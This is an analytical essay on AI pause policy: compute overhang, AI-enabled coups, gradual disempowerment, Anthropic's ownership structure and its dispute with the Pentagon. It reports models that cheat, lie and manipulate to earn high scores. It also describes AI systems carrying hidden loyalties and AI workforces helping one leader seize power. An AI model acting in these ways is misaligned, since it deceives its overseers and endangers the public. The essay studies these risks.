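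Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In lectures that November, he argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, some apparent progress may only make the danger harder to see. Bostrom's models leave out this possibility because they assume that safety work always lowers the risk.

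Meanwhile, progress in AI capabilities is accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Alignment work that continued at a steady pace would therefore fall further behind.

Hopes for much faster safety progress depend largely on AI doing the research. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. If they could also do reliable alignment research, safety work would speed up along with capabilities, much as Bostrom assumes. But a model that cheats to get high scores might produce alignment research that looks convincing but is unsound. Researchers would have to check its work, and Westover thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make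 a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

None of this gives a number for the yearly fall in risk. A fall as fast as 90% a year would suit Amodei's plan best, but this makes such a rate look very optimistic.

A delay can be useful even if alignment research is slow. Companies could use the time to protect their models from theft and watch their agents more closely, and governments could negotiate. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake later when it matters most. A short pause can give developers time to fix faults they already understand, such as the internet access that led OpenAI to pause in September 2026. It is much less likely to be enough for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

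### Could a pause store up a jump?

Hardware and methods might keep improving during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been.

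A brief pause would create only a small overhang of computing power, but one that lasts for years could create an enormous one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, developers would have about 12% more computing power after a six-week pause, 2.6 times as much after a year and nearly 120 times as much after five years.

A badly timed pause could reduce the time available for safety work. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when developers have ten times today's computing power, and they must solve alignment before they have a hundred times as much. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, they enter this critical period after 2.4 years and spend another 2.4 years in it. Now suppose a government stops training today, chip production continues and developers catch up immediately when the pause ends. A two-year pause changes nothing,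 because they catch up before the critical period begins. After a three-year pause, they have nearly 18 times today's computing power and only 1.8 years of the critical period left. If the three-year pause began at the start of the critical period instead, they would have three years there, but their computing power would then jump past a hundred times today's level. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) warns that pausing and resuming too early may not give developers any extra time when they need it most, and may give them less.

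In practice, developers could not catch up immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product, though companies could do some of the preparation during a pause. Chip production might also slow, since companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not use them for training, but they would still need chips to serve customers. Some spare capacity exists even without a pause, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

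Whether methods also accumulate during a pause depends on how much computing power it takes to find them. If progress requires large experiments, a pause that stops those experiments also stops most new methods, and the overhang consists mainly of hardware. If people or AIs can find better algorithms with little computing power, methods will accumulate even if the supply of chips stops growing. In that case, limiting training is not enough to prevent an overhang, which is why Plan S also bans research into more efficient methods.

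The danger is greatest after a long agreement that allows AI to become very capable before capping it, as Plan A does. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a country breaking such an agreement might complete an intelligence explosion within days. Plan A relies on destroying chips if the deal collapses, but inspectors might take too long to notice a violation. The cheating country might also copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere just before it lost its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Forethought suggests guardrails to stop AIs everywhere from searching for weaknesses in the verification system.

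Ending a pause gradually would avoid much of this problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the computing power used for research, a tax that rises as a company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs. Regulators could raise the caps slowly, so developers would never gain access to all the unused chips at once. A country could still break the caps, and the more unused chips it had, the more it could gain by doing so.

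## How advanced AI could concentrate power

If safety work succeeds, AI systems will do what the people in charge of them want. That would remove the danger of machines beyond human control, but it could make the people giving the orders more powerful than anyone in history. A small group might use AI to overthrow a government. Most people could also lose their influence gradually, without anyone planning it, as the economy and the state stopped depending on them.

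### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* that modern states rely on people's work for most of their tax revenue, on officials who can use their own judgement when applying the law, and on soldiers and police who can disobey orders. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers and police come from may find that nobody defends it. This dependence may protect ordinary people even more than elections do. The paper cites research that links the spread of public schooling and political rights to states' need for educated workers and willing soldiers.

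Other large undertakings need cooperation too. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads such a project has to convince the people working on it that it is good, or at least acceptable.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much protection the need for human help can give. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people, that chance is about 90%. Real people influence one another, and many stand aside once a coup looks certain to succeed. Some coups have therefore needed only a few battalions, though even those contain many people who could refuse.

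AI might do the work of nearly all the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons development, and can also control robots. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, one company could probably run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three things that could then make a coup much easier: AI workers loyal only to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

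### AI workers that obey one person

A leader has to earn people's loyalty and can lose it, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person unconditionally. They might do so without intending to help anyone seize power. For example, an AI company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because further ethical limits would slow their work. A president who commands the armed forces might insist that military robots obey him. If war seemed close, the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders from him.

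Heads of state, military commanders and the heads of AI companies are in the best position to use this kind of loyalty, since they already have the authority to give orders. Forethought recommends training AI systems to put the law above any leader's instructions, and dividing control of military systems so that no one person commands enough of them for a coup. Orders could go through human officers who each control a small group of machines, or require approval from several officials, with a court able to veto them. A more tentative proposal is to forbid autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

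It is hard to say what obeying the law would mean in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about who is in charge. If AI systems deferred completely to a court or committee, its members could use them to take power. Today, few soldiers would support a supreme court that announced it would govern the country. AI systems could instead interpret the law for themselves, but then somebody might find a loophole that no one had foreseen. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that can decide their orders are illegal. Forethought advises testing models in advance on as many strange cases as possible, which should prevent some failures but cannot cover every crisis.

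### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving somebody else. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that this deception was still easy to detect, and that nobody could build it into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

Once AI does most of the research, people will notice less of what their colleagues are doing. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next model loyal to him, and no other human would need to know. That model could then build the same loyalty into its successors, including any that a government or an army later bought. Company executives have the best opportunity to do this, but a senior employee, an official or a foreign state might also try.

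Several safeguards could make it harder to plant a hidden aim in a model. Companies can divide development between separate teams, have more than one person review all the code, and protect their models against tampering, even by the most senior staff. Independent auditors can search a model for hidden aims if the company lets them see its training data, its code and the model's internals. Much of this would also help with alignment, since the search for a hidden aim is similar whether someone planted it or it arose by accident.

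Governments can also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised company does not control all of it. This fails if the suppliers all use the same company's AI to design their products. Auditing has a similar weakness when one company is far ahead, because only its own AI may be good enough to find a hidden loyalty, and that AI might have the same loyalty.

### Exclusive access to the best systems

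If everyone had equally capable AI, groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to become more unequal for several reasons. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can compete. The first company to automate its research may pull ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for national security. Within a company, executives could demand versions without the usual restrictions, while AI might replace the employees who now work with new models. Senior officials and military leaders could also claim special access.

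Sharing everything would prevent this but would give dangerous tools to terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore proposes different rules for different abilities.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise employees, auditors and all the main political parties |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
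| AI research | Employees from several teams, and outside auditors |
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies watching them |

Companies would also have to tell outsiders what their unreleased models can do. Otherwise, outsiders would not know that a small group had a large advantage. Forethought advises against a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary, because no rival could check its systems.

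### Taking power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons would not provide this protection unless someone built it into them. A leader they obeyed could use them to stage a coup, and so could anyone they had been secretly designed to obey. A group with far better hacking tools than everyone else might also take control of them.

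A company or an official might instead build a private military force. Today this takes so many people and so much time that the government would notice. If AI could design weapons and robots could make them, a few people might do it quickly and in secret. This route is the most speculative, because it requires a huge technological lead and extensive industry that nobody inspects. Forethought recommends government oversight of advanced weapons research and of any automated factory that could quickly switch to making weapons.

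An elected leader could take power without robots by weakening courts, legislatures and electoral commissions while remaining in office, which political scientists call backsliding. AI could replace officials who would have refused improper orders or told the press about them. It could also give a government enough staff to watch its opponents closely and prosecute them for every minor offence, while ignoring the same offences by its allies. Many of these steps might be legal. Of these dangers, backsliding requires the least advanced AI, and elected leaders have already done it without any, so it is probably the most urgent.

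Whoever took power might be very hard to remove. Strikes would achieve little if AI did all the work, and AI systems could go on carrying out a dictator's wishes after his death. Hadshar notes that seizing one government is a long way from controlling the world, although the country with the best AI might come to dominate others. Misaligned AI systems might also help the plotters take power and then take it from them.

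A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might first remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. In addition, many people would seize power only if they got an easy chance, and safeguards can prevent such chances. Most powerful people should support safeguards for now, since none of them can be sure of being the one who ends up in control.

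### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their societies even if nobody plots and every AI system does what its users ask. People influence what the economy produces because they earn money and choose how to spend it. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, more of the money now paid to workers will go to the owners of data centres, factories and land.

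Competition would make it hard to resist handing decisions to AI. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that leaves them to faster AI systems, and states may face the same pressure. In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. These outcomes differ from Hadshar's scenarios, which end with a few humans in charge, because there may be nobody in charge.

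Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in The Intelligence Curse (2025). A government funded by taxes on people's work has a financial reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government funded by oil has much less reason to do so, and many countries rich in oil or minerals have neglected their citizens, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine fear that states funded by taxes on AI companies would neglect their citizens too. In 2022, the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got 11.5% of its government revenue from corporate taxes. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

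Drago and Laine's own examples show that resource wealth need not lead rulers to neglect their people. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies with similar resource income per person. By 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones would feel threatened. If they are right, people need strong democratic institutions before AI takes over most work, because they will have little leverage to demand them afterwards.

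The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But in a democracy a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and unemployed voters would have good reason to elect a party that taxed AI companies heavily. Kulveit and colleagues object that people living on government payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America where candidates still compete in elections by offering the most generous payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few company owners decide foreign policy and what people see in the news.

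Money would also buy more power than it does now. Even a billionaire cannot easily build a huge workforce today, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are hard to coordinate in very large numbers. Expanding an AI workforce would require only enough computing power to run more copies of the system. Hadshar therefore expects rich people to buy AI labour and use it to earn more wealth, though a shortage of chips could slow this.

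People could organise against all this if they understood it in time. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries that events will move too fast to follow and that companies will hide what their best systems can do. People may also rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. She considers this the least studied part of the problem. Nobody yet knows how persuasive AI will be.

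### Reasons for doubt

These arguments assume that AI will become much more capable. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI stopped improving, she would worry only about the moderate concentration of power that large companies already have. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. Continued progress seems a reasonable assumption for the next few years, given the acceleration of 2026, but that does not mean people will lose political influence at the same speed.

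Competition among AI companies gives some protection against concentrated power. As long as the leading developers stay only months apart and open-weight models are not far behind, no group has far better AI than everyone else, and one company's systems can help check another's. But a gap of a few months will matter more if AI speeds up research. Competition also would not stop a president from buying AI workers that obey only him, because he would need just one willing supplier.

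AI could instead spread power if many people can use it. Hadshar mentions that it might help governments find out what citizens want and help citizens see what governments are doing. A small charity or newspaper could do work that now requires a large staff. Still, access to the same model does not make people equally powerful if one can afford to run a million copies and another only one.

Existing laws forbid most of the worst ways to concentrate power, and powerful people will use those laws to defend their own positions. But courts rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If AI systems replaced those people, enforcement would depend on whether the systems followed the law.

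Physical work may take longer to automate. While people still run power stations and serve as soldiers, they can strike or disobey. Forethought accepts that robots must improve considerably before they can replace people in all such jobs. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, so cost would probably not delay their use for long. A shortage of capable robots would make a military coup harder, but it would do little to stop an elected leader from using AI in government offices.

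Some people might accept some concentration of power for the sake of safety. A sole developer would not need to cut corners to beat rivals, and fewer people could misuse its AI to make biological weapons. Hadshar answers that regulation, international agreements and better alignment could reduce the same dangers. She adds that a struggle for total control would encourage everyone involved to take bigger risks.

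### Who controls Anthropic

Very few people already control Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the sale raised $81.3 billion in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the five classes of stock in the filing.

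| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1%, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and can remove a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
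| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder owns about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering. Together with the Class F share, this gives the seven founders about 61% of the vote on most matters, although they own less than a quarter of the Class A stock. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the Class F vote, which ends only when the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

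The founders cannot choose the whole board, because the trust elects most of the directors. The trust has five seats for independent trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but they could appoint directors who would. The trust's power also exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules on independence. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

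Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds power.

Seven founders and a few trustees have the final say over Anthropic, one of the world's most advanced AI developers, and nobody else can buy enough shares to outvote them. This concentrates power, but it is not evidence that any of them wants more. The arrangement also lets Anthropic postpone a profitable model without fear of a shareholder revolt. The dangers that Forethought describes depend more on whether an executive can use an unreleased model without anyone else knowing, which the share structure does not determine.

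### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments may try to remove the limits companies place on their AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Adevărul, this ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other Pentagon contractors from using its technology.

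The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California rejected one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software. It dropped the claim that the company could interfere with the government's version of Claude once it was in use, but the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

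In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

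Forethought's analysis gives each side a reasonable argument. An army should worry about a developer's influence over the AI it uses, because that influence could be used to put hidden loyalties into military systems. But Forethought also wants contracts to limit what governments can do with AI systems, and it wants the systems to refuse illegal orders. If courts treat a model's refusals as evidence of a security risk, developers have a reason to supply the government with models that refuse less.

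The dispute also shows how weak a contract can be as a safeguard. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, but it could punish the company and look for another supplier. This doesn't prove that officials meant to use Claude against Americans, and the California ruling is some evidence that courts can still restrain the government. However, Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford to refuse.

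## Whether a delay would spread power or concentrate it

One argument for delay is that it would help slow institutions keep up with the people who control AI. Nine months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, for example, American courts have still not settled the dispute, and AI models change a great deal in that time. But somebody has to impose a delay and choose whom it binds, which can give more power to governments or to the leading companies.

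### What happens to a nine-month lead

Suppose one developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for six months while the rival carries on, its lead shrinks to three months. If both stop for six months, its lead is still nine months. The table adds some other kinds of delay.

| Delay | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| Only the leader stops for six months | It shrinks to 3 months |
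| Both stop for six months | It stays at 9 months |
| Both work at half speed | The rival needs 18 months to reach the leader's present level instead of 9 |
| Only developers at the frontier must wait 90 days before using a new model for research | It disappears after 21 months |
| Nobody may go beyond the leader's present level for a year | It disappears after 9 months |
| The leader keeps each new model from the public for six months but uses it internally | It stays at 9 months over the rival, and the public falls six months further behind |

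The 21-month figure is based on the same assumption as before, that a 90-day wait lengthens the work on each model from four months to seven. Here only the leader waits, so it loses three months of its lead in every seven. None of the figures include the slowing effect that a leader's pause also has on its rivals. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show how large that effect is.

The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of the power it gives, because the same lead represents much more progress once AI speeds up research. A speed limit on everyone would keep the leader in front but make it harder to turn a small lead into dominance.

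A complete stop has the drawback of prolonging the leader's advantage. Without a stop, the rival reaches the leader's present level in nine months. If both stop for two years, the rival takes 33 months, and until then only the leader has a model that good. This hardly matters if anyone can buy access to the model, but it could matter a great deal if the leader has never released it.

### What institutions could do with the time

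In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. American competition policy has moved slowly. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and its successors did not ask for advice on new ones until February 2026. By July they had issued no replacement, so AI companies still had no official guidance on which safety agreements were legal.

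More time helps only if legislators use it, and slower progress might make them feel less urgency. The White House responded quickly to the alarm of September 2026. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, the heads of five companies and OpenAI's president signed a voluntary one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it asks AI companies to monitor their models, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. The quick response suggests that governments are more likely to act after frightening events than when they are simply given more time.

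A slower pace would also give the public more time to find out what is happening. It would not stop powerful people from deliberately confusing the public, which Hadshar also fears, so outsiders would still need to know what companies' unreleased models can do.

Safeguards against a coup are easier to adopt while officials and officers still hold the jobs that AI could take over. They can insist that AI systems obey the law before those systems replace them, but not afterwards. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a government staffed by AI might also have no good substitute for human whistleblowers. A delay before AI replaces these people would therefore do more to protect democracy than an equally long delay afterwards.

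However, most proposals would delay the training of better models but leave governments free to use the ones they have. An elected leader who wanted to replace uncooperative officials with existing AI could still do so during a pause. This kind of backsliding needs the least advanced AI, so a pause on frontier training would do the least to prevent it. Rules on what governments may automate would do more to prevent it.

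### Armies and inspectors

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire that concern power. Exempting the armed forces could lead to more destructive uses of AI and make a coup easier. Parties to a treaty might cheat, and work might go underground or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Even calling for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify their rivalry. Leading AI companies might respond to such calls by uniting against critics and sidelining the researchers who warn of danger.

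Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of this is, and no country has tried a long pause, so there is no direct evidence. But an exemption could have a large effect. If all open development stopped for two years while a secret military project that started nine months behind kept working at its usual speed, the project would end up 15 months ahead of everyone else, and very few people would know it existed.

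Governments can already delay AI without a new law. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar reports that it used export controls because it had no AI safety law to use. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages.

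The bans were short and the stated reason was plausible, but a few officials decided who could use some of the world's most capable models, and no legislature had told them what standard to apply. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would leave less to the president's discretion. This is one way legislating for delay could spread power, though the same law could concentrate it if it let officials grant exceptions as they liked.

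The longer a pause lasts, the further its enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, as Bostrom fears. At first, inspectors would need to watch only a few enormous data centres. But if the computation needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 15 in eight years, even if chips got no better. A government looking for 15 chips would have to search offices and homes, and it could use the same powers against its opponents.

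Plan S's ban on research into more efficient methods would delay the point at which small clusters become dangerous, but only by policing scientists as well. A pause of a year or two avoids most of the problem because it could end before then. People who want a halt of several decades have to explain how a government could enforce it without watching its citizens far more closely than democracies do now.

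### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through "fearmongering" (Fortune, 2025). He returned to the subject in a post the day after Amodei's essay of September 2026, calling Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and telling them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

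Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that Anthropic has a commercial reason to ask for audits. An audit costs a large company and a small one about the same, so it is a much lighter burden for the large one. Liability for damage grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. The article criticizes the September essay for not mentioning liability. It also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never let a new company into the main long-distance market.

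Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative points out that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The suspicion extends beyond Trump's allies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, warned that the leading laboratories could preserve their position by writing the rules for everyone else (InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies' requests sounded like "moat digging" (NDTV Profit's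 *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the companies had worked together for weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this amounts to an agreement to improve competing products more slowly. They accept that safety may require a pause but object to companies replacing individual responsibility with collective limits, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та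 Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*.

If they win, the leading companies will not be able to agree to stop together without help from the government, so the law will discourage the kind of delay that preserves their leads. A company could still stop alone, which would narrow its lead.

The companies reject the charge. Amodei answered an earlier version of it in August, saying that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training costs, and so would slow the leaders and leave smaller rivals room to grow (Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026)). Lehane said that airlines have long cooperated on safety and that the AI companies need no waiver to do the same. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* adds that their talks seem to concern safety measures rather than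 a general slowdown. It also describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about a few serious dangers. An agreement on how fast to develop AI would go well beyond sharing such information.

Amodei's answer deals with much of the complaint about start-ups. If the rules cost $50 million a year to follow, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend 5%. An exemption spares the smaller company that expense until it grows past the threshold, which may be just when it begins to compete with the leaders. The November essay also answers the point about liability, since companies that followed Amodei's rules could still be sued for negligence.

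Townhall also claims that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones and will catch up unless Washington prevents it. The figure matches Epoch AI's average for 2026, but a four-month lag doesn't show that open models are catching up. A rule that slowed only the frontier would help them close the gap, while one that required every developer to seek approval could stop them.

The airline example is weaker than it looks, because the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares, while the AI proposals concern safety. It still shows what can happen when officials decide who may enter a market. No country has licensed frontier AI long enough to show whether safety rules would have the same effect.

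Motives are harder to judge. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, but a sincere leader and a cynical one might propose the same law. It seems better to ask who would write the details. The six companies that signed the White House accord (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) are all giants. They agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which could later become law. I see more reason to worry about regulatory capture in this arrangement than in Amodei's essays, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

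### Which delays spread power

When the leading developer slows down alone, it does the most to spread power among developers and gives officials no new authority. But the benefit goes to the runner-up. If that is a company with similar standards, competition at the frontier increases. If it is a company or state that would misuse the technology, power is divided more evenly but not more safely.

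A national moratorium keeps domestic AI companies in the same order relative to each other but lets foreign ones catch up. It also strengthens the government that enforces it. If the armed forces are exempt, it is the type of delay most likely to concentrate power within the country, because the military can keep developing AI without civilian competitors.

An international halt would tend to preserve the existing order among states. China's state media accuse Amodei of seeking the same result through pacing. The *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Finance.ua reports that Chinese journalists also compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

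These outlets speak for a government with a stake in the outcome, but they have a point. The Indian Express notes that Amodei combines pacing with chip export controls and measures against model theft and distillation. All of these would keep followers behind. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wants the extra time for public debate, so his plan could give voters more say over AI companies but also make it harder for other countries to catch up. A treaty like Plan S would leave third countries even weaker, since at first only America and China would sit on its Executive Council.

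Limits on the pace of AI development within one country could narrow leads if they applied only near the frontier, as in the example of the 90-day wait, but would keep companies in their current order if they applied to everyone equally. Legislators could choose which effect the limits have when they set the threshold.

Holding back the release of a finished model concentrates power unless the developer also stops using it. *The "Safety" Cartel* gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic has said that the model was far more capable than anything available to the public. Limiting access made sense because defenders need time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool, but it also let one company choose who would have the best AI. A rule that delays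 internal use of a new model along with its release would keep the company from gaining a private advantage during the wait.

### One project or several

A government could also control the pace by merging its leading developers into one project, which could then stop without having to persuade domestic rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because of the danger from concentrated power, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

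A single project would end the race between Western companies. That gain may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rival companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to offer customers more reliable products.

The effect on the West's lead over China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's computing power in one project would probably speed up Western research, and a longer lead would leave more time for a pause near the end of development. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan.

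One project might be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government, but it would also attract more determined spies. Forethought expects that better security would stop small groups more reliably than it would stop China, which would have the means to steal models and a stronger motive.

The disadvantages for the distribution of power are clearer. No rival would check the project's models for hidden loyalties. The project would also have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with worse AI. And it would work more closely with the government than several companies would, so it might become part of the president's power instead of remaining a separate centre of power.

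Good design could reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than it can eliminate a competitor. Nobody has explained why a project with overwhelming power would keep obeying the limits.

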